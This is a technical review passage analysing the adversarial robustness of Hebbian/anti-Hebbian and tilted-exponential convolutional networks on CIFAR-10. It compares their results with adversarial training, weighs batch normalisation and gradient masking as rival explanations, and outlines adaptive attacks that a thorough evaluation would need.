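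The network stops at six blocks partly because Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow never succeeded in training one with more, as they report in *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks* (2022). According to Bakiskan, the inputs to the division became too small to be meaningful. Uniformly small inputs shouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, because the block is scale-invariant. A more likely cause is that nearly all the activations were zero, or small enough for rounding errors to dominate, and the published formula has no constant to prevent division by zero when a block doesn't respond to an image at all.

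## What the tests of the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network show

Cekic and colleagues compared the HaH network with a standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 2/255 | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG-16 | 92.5 | 26.6 | 10.4 | 13.9 |
| HaH | 87.3 | 64.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |

Both attack columns come from AutoAttack, as Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Towards robust, interpretable neural networks via Hebbian/anti-Hebbian learning*, specify.

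The HaH network was about twice as accurate under attack as the standard one, but 5.2 points less accurate on clean images. Even with only a quarter of the usual perturbation budget, the ℓ∞ attack made it misclassify about three in four of the images it had classified correctly. Adversarial training does far better at this budget. A VGG-16 that Puranik and colleagues adversarially trained at 2/255 kept 72.8% accuracy.

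The gain under random noise is much larger. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5, which is 22 times the limit for the ℓ2 attack. The HaH network therefore copes fairly well with random changes much larger than the adversarial ones it handles badly.

### Sparsity and signal-to-noise ratio

Cekic and colleagues checked that the HaH blocks work as intended by measuring the Hoyer ratio at each location. The ratio is 1 if a single channel is active and $\sqrt N$ if all $N$ channels are equally active. With 64 channels, it is 3.6 if 13 are equally active and the rest are inactive, and 8 if all are equally active. In the first six blocks, the HaH network's activations were sparser than the standard network's.

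This result was almost guaranteed, because the threshold zeroes about 80% of each channel. The ratio also doesn't measure strength, so (4, 1, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0) have the same value. Sparsity doesn't prove robustness, since k-WTA zeroed 90% of activations and provided no robustness.

Their signal-to-noise ratio is a more direct measure. Let $s_n$ be the input to block $n$ for a clean image, and $d_n$ the change that random noise in the image makes to it. Then

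$$\mathrm{SNR}_n=10\log_{10}\,\mathrm{mean}\!\left(\frac{\|s_n\|_2^2}{\|d_n\|_2^2}\right)$$

where the mean runs over the test images. If noise moves a vector of length 2 by a distance of 1, the ratio is 4, or about 6 decibels. At 0 decibels, the change is as large as the signal. Dividing all activations by the same number has no effect on the ratio, so the HaH network can't improve it just by rescaling.

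The HaH network had a clearly higher ratio than the standard one, especially in the first six blocks, which is consistent with its better accuracy on noisy images. The ratio is weaker evidence about robustness to attacks, because it averages over random noise and treats every change alike, while an attacker looks for the few changes that alter the label. Replacing the noise with adversarial perturbations would test the hypothesis about strong activations more directly.

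### The number of blocks

Cekic and colleagues also varied the number of HaH blocks from zero to six. Each additional block raised accuracy under noise and under both attacks, but lowered it on clean images. On average, a block raised accuracy by 6.2 points under noise and 1.9 points under the ℓ∞ attack, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

Such a steady trend is unlikely to be chance, but genuine robustness, the loss of batch normalisation and gradient masking would all produce the same rising curve. Batch normalisation may itself make a network vulnerable, and each new HaH block removes one layer of it. Each block also adds another threshold that the attacker's gradients have to pass.

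### Common corruptions

For the corruption tests, Cekic and colleagues added a VGG-16 adversarially trained at 8/255 and used 16 kinds of image corruption. The table groups their results and gives each group's average accuracy in per cent.

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarially trained | HaH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (4 kinds) | 36.4 | 71.2 | 60.0 |
| Blur (4 kinds) | 49.7 | 69.1 | 65.3 |
| Snow, frost, brightness | 74.0 | 60.6 | 77.0 |
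| Fog | 64.5 | 29.7 | 63.3 |
| Low contrast | 23.0 | 18.0 | 76.3 |
| Elastic distortion, pixelation, spatter | 64.8 | 73.1 | 70.7 |
| Mean of all 16 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 67.7 |

HaH was more accurate than the standard network on 13 of the 16 corruptions, and slightly less accurate on fog, brightness and elastic distortion. On fog it outperformed only the adversarially trained network, although Cekic and colleagues single out fog as a strength.

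The lead over adversarial training is less secure. It depends on fog and low contrast, the two corruptions on which adversarial training does worst. Without them, the adversarially trained network is slightly ahead, at 68.8% against 67.5%. The budget used in training matters too. Puranik and colleagues' network, trained at 2/255, averaged 70.6% on the most severe corruptions, against 67.8% for HaH. (The 2022 means probably also cover only the highest of the benchmark's five severity levels, since Puranik and colleagues got similar figures at that level and much higher ones across all five.)

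The 53-point gain on low-contrast images is the most striking result in the table, and it fits the HaH network's insensitivity to the scale of its input.

### Reading the ablation

Cekic and colleagues ran an ablation for each of the three main components, removing that component and retraining the rest of the network. Where the table lists no divisive normalisation, batch normalisation replaces it.

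| Division | Threshold | Hebbian cost | Clean | Noise | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ2, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 87.3 | 64.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| yes | yes | no | 89.7 | 50.4 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| no | yes | yes | 90.4 | 46.7 | 12.3 | 17.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 89.9 | 37.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| no | no | no | 92.5 | 26.6 | 10.4 | 13.9 |

They conclude that all three components play an important role. The complete network supports this, since it loses between 9 and 18 points under the ℓ∞ attack when any one of them is removed. Of the partial versions, however, only the one without division does better than the standard network, which has no defence (last row). The version without the Hebbian cost does slightly worse than the standard network, and the version without the threshold is much easier to attack.

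The gaps between 8.8% or 12.3% and the undefended 10.4% are small enough that they could be partly chance, although the ℓ2 results differ in the same directions. When Puranik and colleagues trained the HaH network five times, the standard error of its ℓ∞ accuracy was about 0.4 points, which implies that single runs typically vary by almost a point. The fall to 3.7% is far too large to be explained by chance.

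The components also combine differently under noise and under attack. If each one added a fixed number of points regardless of the others, the results for the three partial versions would predict 54.0% accuracy for the complete network under noise. The actual figure is 64.0%, so the effects are close to additive. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the same calculation gives 7.2%, but the actual figure is 21.5%. Either the three components protect the network only in combination, or AutoAttack is worse at finding adversarial examples for the complete network than for the partial ones.

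No version had division as its only change, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of division alone. The results are still discouraging for division, because both partial versions that included it did worse under attack than the undefended network, and the one without a threshold did worst of all.

The equations suggest why. Division amplifies faint locations, along with any perturbation there, and helps by changing which locations pass the threshold. Without a threshold, the network still amplifies these locations but does not select among them. On this reading, division prepares activations for thresholding and has little value as a separate defence. When the other two components are present, replacing batch normalisation with division raises ℓ∞ accuracy by 9.2 points.

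### Whether AutoAttack is strong enough

Cekic and colleagues reported that gradient-free attacks gave no additional benefit and concluded that their network's robustness doesn't come from gradient masking. To save space, they published only AutoAttack's combined results and the results of a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

Their argument is somewhat convincing. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, which had done far more damage to a k-WTA network than gradient-based attacks. If it did no additional damage to HaH, then HaH's loss surface is probably less jagged than k-WTA's.

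The threshold is still a reason for doubt. It is a winner-take-all rule that keeps the top 20% of each channel, and an attacker can't tell from ordinary gradients when an activation is close to the cut-off.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, showed how far AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of such a network. They built a program that searches through combinations of known attack techniques for one that suits a given defence. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the accuracies for k-WTA, in per cent, were:

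| k-WTA network | AutoAttack | Searched attack | Searched attack, longer time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.8 | 11.1 | – |
| Adversarial training | 64.9 | 63.6 | 17.7 |

The adversarially trained network lost 47 points, although Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, had failed on all the images in question. Square Attack's failure to lower accuracy further is therefore not enough to rule out gradient masking. Even the search by Yao and colleagues found the weakness only after they raised the time limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack.

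The HaH network had ordinary training, so the top row is the closer comparison. The searched attack lowered accuracy in that row by 8.7 points. A similar drop would take HaH from 21.5% to about 13%, leaving little of its lead over the standard network. HaH may well hold up better than k-WTA, because only six of HaH's layers have the threshold.

The ablation gives mixed evidence about gradient masking. Adding the threshold raises ℓ∞ accuracy by 17.8 points, more than adding either of the other components, but it is also the component most likely to obstruct gradients. In the group's earlier sparse-coding front end, most of the apparent benefit of a thresholding step came from gradient masking. But the HaH threshold also adds 26.5 points under Gaussian noise, which doesn't depend on gradients. The threshold therefore removes some perturbations, though it is still unclear whether it removes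 the ones an attacker would choose.

The minimum-norm attack needed larger perturbations on average to fool HaH than to fool the standard network, under all four norms that Cekic and colleagues tried. But this attack also follows gradients, so it would overestimate the perturbation needed if the gradients were misleading. The perturbations were also small in absolute terms, averaging only a few thousandths of the pixel range under the ℓ∞ norm.

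No group outside the laboratory appears to have published an attack on the HaH network. Puranik and colleagues, who include Madhow, measured 20.0% under the same ℓ∞ AutoAttack, which confirms that the figure is repeatable. Code Ocean, a platform for sharing research code, certified the released software as reproducible, but this certification involves no new attack.

### What an adaptive test would need

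Yao and colleagues divide an adaptive attack into the algorithm and its settings, changes to the network that make it easier to attack, and the loss. A thorough test of the HaH network would combine several of these.

- **A smoother threshold.** The attacker replaces the threshold with a smooth function on the backward pass. A simpler option is to let gradients flow through the top 40% of each channel, so that near misses become visible. Bakiskan and colleagues used a similar trick against their own front end.
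- **No threshold at all.** The attacker perturbs images against a copy without thresholds and transfers them to the real network. Cekic and colleagues already trained a suitable source for the ablation, and AutoAttack breaks it almost completely.
- **A simpler divisor.** The largest average in the image, $M_{max}$, passes its gradient to only one location. The attacker could use a smooth maximum instead, or treat the whole divisor as a constant on the backward pass.
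- **Score differences.** The attacker estimates the slope of the loss from the scores at thousands of randomly perturbed copies of the image. By Yao and colleagues' account, Tramèr and colleagues broke k-WTA with an attack of this kind.
- **Several losses.** In Yao and colleagues' searches, the best attacks used the ratio loss from AutoAttack or a hinge loss, which compares the top two scores, more often than cross-entropy.
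- **More restarts and larger budgets.** Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows. If it levels off, the attack is failing.

The tester would also have to run these attacks on the partial versions. Otherwise a component that merely hides gradients would look like one that protects the network.

### Batch normalisation as a rival explanation

Even if the whole gain is real, competition may not be its only cause. The network replaces batch normalisation with divisive normalisation, so the gain might come mainly from removing batch normalisation.

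Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained networks with and without it. They chose the VGG family because its design predates batch normalisation, so removing the step doesn't break the architecture. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.03. Since their pixel values ran from −2 to 2, this is about 2/255 on the usual scale. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

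| Network | Batch normalisation | Clean | Gaussian noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8 | no | 89.3 | 81.7 | 55.6 |
| | yes | 90.5 | 77 | 40.6 |
| VGG-11 | no | 90.4 | 81.5 | 53.7 |
| | yes | 91.2 | 79.3 | 43.8 |
| VGG-13 | no | 91.7 | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| | yes | 93.0 | 67 | 28.5 |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by about one point but lowered accuracy under attack by 10 to 15 points. The networks with batch normalisation also had a higher learning rate in this experiment, but in another with equal learning rates, batch normalisation still lowered VGG-8's accuracy under attack by 17 points. For VGG-13 the difference is 11.8 points, slightly more than the HaH network's 11.1-point gain under its ℓ∞ attack.

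Galloway and colleagues argue that batch normalisation discards information. It gives every channel the same mean and variance over a batch, so the overall size of the activations no longer distinguishes clear examples from ambiguous ones. They did not intend their tests as a formal security evaluation, but they checked for masking by transferring perturbations between ImageNet networks, and the results agreed with those of the white-box attack.

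Other training choices can matter as much. Galloway and colleagues trained small networks on enlarged MNIST digits and attacked them with a perturbation budget of 0.1. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised accuracy under attack from 53.2% to 87.9% without batch normalisation, and from 8.6% to 66.2% with it. An undefended network's robustness therefore depends heavily on how it was trained, so comparisons between papers are unreliable.

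### Replies to Galloway and colleagues

Later researchers mostly accept that batch normalisation can make a network more vulnerable, but disagree about why. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) traces the problem to the stored means and variances. Adversarial images shift the distribution of activations, so the values stored during training no longer fit. Using the current batch's statistics instead improved robustness, but this is awkward in practice because the label predicted for an image then depends on the other images in the batch.

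Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found that the problem isn't specific to batch normalisation. They also tested layer normalisation, group normalisation and instance normalisation, which standardises each channel of each image separately. All three compute the divisor from the image itself, as HaH does. The CIFAR-10 accuracies under PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, were:

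| Normalisation | VGG-11 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| Batch | 39.3 | 28.6 | 9.2 |
| Layer | 42.4 | 28.9 | 7.2 |
| Group | 39.4 | 26.7 | 6.4 |
| Instance | 31.4 | 13.4 | 10.8 |

Every kind of normalisation lowered accuracy under attack. Benz and colleagues suggest that normalisation helps a network learn non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. In support of this, they found that the gradients at an image and at a slightly noisy copy of it point in less similar directions when the network has batch normalisation.

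For HaH, the important comparison is between batch and layer normalisation on VGG-16. They gave 28.6% and 28.9%, so computing the divisor from the image instead of using a stored one made almost no difference. Instance normalisation, like HaH, gave strong results on low-contrast images. It made VGG-16 unusually accurate on them but also the least robust to attack, so HaH's strong result on contrast is not evidence of adversarial robustness.

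The choice of baseline also matters. Benz and colleagues' ordinary VGG-16 with batch normalisation kept 28.6% accuracy under this PGD attack, slightly more than the HaH network's 27.6% under AutoAttack at the same budget. PGD is weaker than AutoAttack, and the two networks were trained differently, so these similar accuracies don't show that the networks are equally robust. They are still a reason to compare HaH with several well-tuned standard networks instead of one.

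Two other papers try to make batch normalisation safer without removing it. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, took a network that had learned fragile features and adversarially trained only its batch normalisation layers, which gave it moderate robustness. Batch normalisation can therefore be part of a fairly robust network if its parameters are trained for that purpose, although the same procedure failed on random features.

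Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, adjust the estimated statistics instead. They shrink the channel means towards zero and add to each variance a small amount based on all the channels' variances. They report better accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. But in their proof they model the perturbation as zero-mean random noise independent of the image. This poorly describes an attacker who chooses a perturbation for each image.

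### Lipschitz growth in deep normalised networks

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, gave a theoretical reason for the vulnerability. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. They proved that for every depth $m$ there are weights for which a network with batch normalisation satisfies

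$$\mathrm{Lip}\;\ge\;C\,e^{\gamma m}$$

with positive constants $C$ and $\gamma$. This holds even when the layers are linear and the weight matrices only rotate their inputs, so that normalisation must cause all of the growth.

For example, suppose two channels are almost identical across a batch, and a filter in the next layer takes the difference between them. The filter's output is tiny, and most of it may come from a perturbation. Normalisation then scales this output up to the same size as every other channel's. Repeating this in many layers compounds the effect. In the proof, the clean input is a matrix of low rank (some of its columns are combinations of others), and a tiny perturbation makes the columns independent.

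To test a prediction of the theory, Soleymani and colleagues also added noise to CIFAR-10 images and classified them with a trained 56-layer ResNet. Noise that introduced new directions into the image matrix harmed classification much more than equally strong noise that stayed within the image's existing directions. However, all the networks in these experiments had batch normalisation, and noise built from the image's own patterns may be easier for any network to tolerate.

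The theorem describes a worst case. When Soleymani and colleagues compared random pairs of nearby inputs, the ratio hardly grew with depth. The theorem also assumes that the network computes its statistics from the current batch, while a deployed classifier uses stored ones. Some of the danger remains with stored statistics, because the network still amplifies a channel with a small stored variance by a large fixed factor.

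The theory gives no reason to prefer the HaH division. Because a HaH block $f$ ignores the scale of its input, its gradients satisfy, for any positive $\alpha$,

$$\nabla f(\alpha x)=\frac1\alpha\,\nabla f(x)$$

The block becomes ten times as sensitive when its input is one-tenth as strong, and its sensitivity grows without limit as the input approaches zero. Batch normalisation with stored statistics doesn't have this problem, because its divisor is fixed.

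### How much of the HaH gain the rival can explain

With batch normalisation still in place, the threshold and the Hebbian cost raised accuracy under noise from 26.6% to 46.7%. Removing batch normalisation can't explain this increase, which is more than half of the total gain. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the same two components added only 1.9 of the 11.1 points gained. The other 9.2 came with the switch from batch normalisation to divisive normalisation, so removing batch normalisation could in principle explain most of the gain under attack.

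Two observations count against the idea that removing batch normalisation explains the HaH network's robustness. The network keeps batch normalisation in its seven later convolutional layers, and Galloway and colleagues found that a single batch-normalisation layer lowered a small MNIST network's accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9%. More directly, the version with division but no threshold also lacked batch normalisation in its first six layers, and it scored 3.7%. If removing batch normalisation from those layers helps, then division must do enough harm to cancel the benefit.

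Two more training runs would do much to separate these effects. One would use a standard VGG-16 with batch normalisation removed from its first six layers and not replaced. The other would use a HaH network that keeps the threshold and the Hebbian cost but has neither division nor batch normalisation in those layers. Both networks should be trainable, since Benz and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with no normalisation to 91.9% clean accuracy. If the second network matched the full HaH network's 21.5%, division would have contributed nothing.

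## Competition by softmax, 2023 to 2024

Units in the HaH network compete through a shared divisor, which leaves the ratios between channels at a location unchanged. Upamanyu Madhow's group next replaced the divisor with a softmax, which changes those ratios. Puranik and colleagues call the result a tilted exponential (TEXP) layer. They put one TEXP layer at the front of a VGG-16, whereas HaH had changed six layers, and they justified the design with communication theory instead of neuroscience.

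### A receiver that matches templates

Suppose a radio receiver knows the $M$ signals that a sender might transmit, and has to work out which one arrived. If the sender chose signal $w_i$, the receiver gets

$$x=w_i+n$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\nu^2$ in every dimension. The receiver computes $a_i=w_i^\top x$ for each known signal, a step called matched filtering. For a signal $s$, a filter $w$ has a signal-to-noise ratio of $(w^\top s)^2/(\nu^2\|w\|_2^2)$, which is highest when $w$ points in the same direction as $s$.

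A convolutional layer compares each filter with an image patch by taking their inner product, the same calculation a receiver can use to compare a noisy signal with known templates. Puranik and colleagues therefore treat the filters as signal templates and the patch as a noisy copy of one of them.

Matched filters are the best linear filters against Gaussian noise and against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget, but not against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can move the output of a filter with weights $w$ by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For the signal $s=(0.6, 0.8)$, the matched filter responds with 1.0 and the attacker can move that response by $1.4\varepsilon$, a ratio of $0.71/\varepsilon$. The filter $(0, 1)$ has a higher ratio, $0.8/\varepsilon$. The theory therefore gives no direct reason to expect robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

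### Learning the templates

A network has to learn its templates from data. If template $i$ is the right one, the density of $x$, relative to its density under noise alone, is

$$\frac{e^{-\|x-w_i\|^2/2\nu^2}}{e^{-\|x\|^2/2\nu^2}}=\exp\!\left(\frac{w_i^\top x-\|w_i\|^2/2}{\nu^2}\right)$$

If all templates have the same length, the term $\|w_i\|^2/2$ is a constant, and Puranik and colleagues drop it. With $t=1/\nu^2$, the average over $M$ equally likely templates is

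$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{t a_i}$$

The number $t$ is the tilt. Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the templates that make the training data most probable, so training maximises the logarithm of this average. In a convolutional layer with $L$ locations, the objective is

$$\mathcal L_{TEXP}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1t\log\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{t\,y_i(l)}\right)$$

where $y_i(l)$ is the response of filter $i$ at location $l$, divided by the filter's length as in HaH. The network minimises the cross-entropy minus $\alpha\,\mathcal L_{TEXP}$, with $\alpha=0.001$.

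The TEXP objective rises smoothly from the average response towards the largest one as the tilt grows. For responses of 2, 1 and 0, whose average is 1, it is 1.06 at a tilt of 0.192 and 1.51 at 1.92. Unlike HaH, which sorts the activations and rewards the top 10%, TEXP needs no sorting.

At one location, the gradient for filter $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{t y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t y_j}}\cdot\frac{1}{\|w_i\|_2}\left(x-\frac{w_i^\top x}{\|w_i\|_2^2}\,w_i\right)$$

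As in HaH's Hebbian update, the bracketed term turns the filter towards the patch, and the softmax fraction in front of it sets how strongly. With responses of 2, 1 and 0 and a tilt of 1.92, the three filters get 86%, 13% and 2% of the total weight. For filters of unit length, this update is SoftHebb's learning rule without the bias.

This rule never turns a filter away from the patch. Puranik and colleagues also describe a balanced objective, which subtracts $1/M$ from each fraction and so turns away the filters with a below-average share. They tested both objectives on artificial data made of two signals plus noise, with 20 random filters and no labels. Under both, some filters aligned with each signal. The others matched the signals weakly or negatively under the basic objective, and always negatively under the balanced one. Their main image experiments use the basic objective.

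### Why training and inference use different tilts

Since $t=1/\nu^2$, a high tilt assumes little noise. Training images are clean, so Puranik and colleagues use a high tilt for the objective. Test images may have damage that the network has never met, so they use a lower tilt for inference. For a filter with $D=27$ weights, they set

$$t_{inf}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}=0.192,\qquad t=\frac{10}{\sqrt{D}}=1.92$$

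The square root is there because a patch's length grows roughly as $\sqrt D$, and the responses grow with it.

These tilts are not realistic estimates of image noise. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a tilt of 0.192 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 2.3, more than twice the full pixel range. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would correspond to a tilt of 100. In the model, "noise" also includes the mismatch between real patches and the templates. Puranik and colleagues acknowledge that they have no concrete guidelines for choosing the tilts.

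### The layer at test time

The layer replaces the first ReLU and batch normalisation with a softmax and a per-channel threshold:

$$p_i(l)=\frac{e^{t_{inf}y_i(l)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{t_{inf}y_j(l)}},\qquad o_i(l)=\begin{cases}p_i(l)&\text{if }p_i(l)\ge m_i+0.5\,s_i\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the receiver model, $p_i(l)$ is the probability that template $i$ produced the patch. $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of channel $i$'s softmax outputs across the current image. If those outputs followed a normal distribution, about 31% would pass. Avoiding the sort saves time. One pass through the training data takes 8.2 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 34.6 seconds for HaH and 5.9 seconds for the standard network.

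The ratio of two softmax outputs depends on the difference between the responses, $p_i/p_j=e^{t_{inf}(y_i-y_j)}$. At the published tilt, competition is weak. Responses of (4, 1, 1, 0) become (0.39, 0.22, 0.22, 0.18), so a ratio of 4 to 1 shrinks to 1.8 to 1, and the filter that didn't respond gets almost a fifth of the total. The Hoyer ratio rises from 1.41 to 1.90, close to its maximum of 2 for four channels, so the outputs are less sparse than the responses.

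Puranik and colleagues write that the softmax leads to a sparse code because large activations suppress small ones. This is true at high tilts, such as 1.92, where the strongest filter in the example would get 99% of the total. At a tilt of 0.192, the sparsity has to come from the threshold.

### Robustness or saturation

Puranik and colleagues explain why the softmax should help with a layer of only two units. If $\Delta$ is the gap between their responses, the first unit's output and its slope are

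$$z=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t\Delta}},\qquad \frac{dz}{d\Delta}=t\,z(1-z)$$

| Gap $\Delta$ | Output at tilt 0.192 | Slope at tilt 0.192 | Slope at tilt 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.044 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.021 | almost 0 |

Unlike a ReLU, the softmax passes on less of a change as the gap widens, and the training objective is meant to widen it.

The effect is small at the published tilt. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a patch of 27 numbers has a length of at most 5.2, so the responses of two unit-length filters can differ by at most 10.4. That happens only if the filters are exact opposites and the patch is pure white. At a gap of 3, the slope has fallen by just 8%. (Standardised pixel values would allow wider gaps.)

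The slopes are small partly because of the output's scale. The next layer can multiply its input by 20, and the batch normalisation after its convolution would cancel any constant factor. A fairer measure compares the slope with the output's whole range. As the gap goes from −10 to 10, the output rises from 0.13 to 0.87, an average slope of 0.037. Compared with a straight line over the same range, the softmax is 42% less sensitive at the ends and 29% more sensitive when the responses are equal. Rescaling can't remove this curvature, so some of the protection is real, but only when the responses are far apart.

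Raising the tilt from 0.192 to 1.92 lowers the slope only where the gap exceeds about 1.9. At smaller gaps it raises the slope, by a factor of ten when the gap is zero. Puranik and colleagues say that sensitivity falls as the tilt rises, but in this comparison that is true only at the larger gaps.

*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) proposed defending networks by driving their activations into a highly saturated regime. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) found that the attacks had failed only because of numerical problems in computing the gradients, and that a simple trick to stabilise the gradient estimates made the networks easy to attack. TEXP's softmax is far from saturated at test time and its slope stays well above zero, so it shouldn't hide gradients. The threshold is more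 likely to hide them.

### Nearly equal outputs and a hard threshold

Suppose one filter's responses across an image follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the softmax denominator is about the same everywhere. With 64 filters, this filter's softmax outputs average 0.0156 with a standard deviation of 0.003, which puts the threshold at about 0.017. A response two standard deviations above the mean gives 0.023. After thresholding, nearly all of the filter's outputs are either zero or between 0.017 and 0.023, so the next layer receives something close to an on/off map.

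This could make the network more robust. At $\varepsilon=2/255$, an attacker can move a response by at most 0.041, which changes a surviving output by about 0.8%. Only about 3% of the responses in this example are close enough to the threshold for that change to switch them on or off.

The threshold in TEXP could also mislead a gradient attack. Switching a unit off changes its output by 100%, about 125 times as much as the smooth change, but the gradient reflects only the smooth change. Replacing the threshold with a smooth function on the backward pass would therefore matter even more for TEXP than for HaH, although TEXP has only one such layer, compared with six in HaH.

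### HaH, TEXP and adversarial training at one budget

Puranik and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network five times and attacked it with the standard AutoAttack. They adversarially trained two of the networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ2, 0.25 | ℓ1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG-16 | 92.3 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
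| HaH | 87.7 | 20.0 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| TEXP | 88.3 | 41.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 |
| Adversarial training | 88.0 | 72.8 | 72.6 | 51.3 |
| TEXP with adversarial training | 86.4 | 66.8 | 71.0 | 64.5 |

TEXP doubles HaH's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with one modified layer, and its clean accuracy is slightly better. Under ℓ2 attacks, TEXP kept 50.9% accuracy, while HaH kept less than the 34.0% that Benz and colleagues' VGG-16 kept without any normalisation. The VGG-16 was tested at the same ℓ2 budget, but with PGD, a weaker attack than the one used on TEXP.

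Adversarial training still produces a much more robust model than TEXP. The two have almost the same clean accuracy, but the adversarially trained model is 31 points more accurate under the ℓ∞ attack, the kind it was trained against. TEXP comes within five points of it only under the ℓ1 attack.

Combining the two lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 6.1 points and raises ℓ1 accuracy by 13.2. Both differences are many times larger than the standard errors, which are below 0.8 points. Leaving TEXP out is better if only ℓ∞ attacks are expected. If the attacker's norm is unknown, the combination looks better, because its lowest accuracy in the three columns is 64.5%, compared with 51.3% without TEXP.

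The ℓ1 gain may come from the limit on a TEXP layer's outputs, which never add up to more than 1 at any one location. An ℓ1 attacker tends to make large changes to a few pixels, and in a ReLU layer those changes can produce very large activations. The group's sparse-coding front end had also done unusually well under ℓ1 attacks. Puranik and colleagues didn't include a network adversarially trained on several norms at once, which would be a natural comparison.

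The ℓ∞ loss could be a side effect of the threshold, which may keep the attack used in training from finding damaging perturbations, as k-WTA probably did.

Puranik and colleagues describe all these attacks as "mild" and leave strong ones to future work. They use a quarter of the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets and half the usual ℓ2 budget, and they give no results at the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

### What each part adds

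They also added the parts one at a time, training one network at each stage. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ2, 0.25 | ℓ1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG-16 | 92.3 | 24.1 | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| Threshold instead of ReLU | 91.6 | 39.1 | 16.1 | 20.5 | 15.1 |
| Softmax instead of batch normalisation as well | 90.0 | 60.8 | 24.5 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
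| Training objective as well (full TEXP) | 88.1 | 75.5 | 42.0 | 51.4 | 47.2 |

The most encouraging result in the paper is that the training objective accounts for 17.5 of the 31.8 points gained under the ℓ∞ attack, more than the threshold and softmax together. The networks in the last two rows have the same architecture, so neither the removal of batch normalisation nor the mere presence of a threshold can explain the difference between them. Better-aligned filters can explain it, but the objective could still have made the gradients less useful to the attacker by changing how many responses lie near the cut-off.

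The softmax row is harder to interpret because it adds the softmax and removes batch normalisation in one step, so the 8.4-point gain could come from either change. Testing a network with the objective but no softmax would also have helped show whether the filters need competition at test time.

An earlier experiment suggests that the filters matter more than the softmax. To test whether SoftHebb owed its robustness to the softmax, Moraitis and colleagues put one in the hidden layer of an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. This network reached only 94.4% clean accuracy on MNIST and was still much less robust than SoftHebb. They concluded that SoftHebb's learned features made it robust.

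The threshold alone adds only about six points. Puranik and colleagues treat this version as a stand-in for stochastic activation pruning and conclude that removing weak activations does little unless training has first strengthened the others.

### The 2023 version and a sign of masking

*Robust Deep Learning via Layerwise Tilted Exponentials* (Puranik, Beirami and colleagues, 2023), the workshop paper that preceded this one, used a different design for the layer. The softmax ran over all 65,536 of the layer's outputs at once, and the threshold kept the top 20% of each channel. Every output in an image had the same denominator, so the softmax could not change the order of the values within a channel and had no effect on which ones passed the threshold.

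That version scored 27.6% under the ℓ∞ attack, while a single run of the later version scored 42.0%. The tilts and the threshold rule also changed between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pool. The result is still consistent with the idea that competition helps by changing which units pass the threshold.

The two papers also allow a comparison of attacks. The 2023 paper used only the two APGD attacks, which follow gradients, while the 2024 paper used all four parts of AutoAttack. One network, with the older layer, the balanced objective and adversarial training, appears in both papers, judging by its identical accuracy on clean, noisy and corrupted images. Its ℓ∞ accuracy was 70.7% in the first paper and 63.4% in the second.

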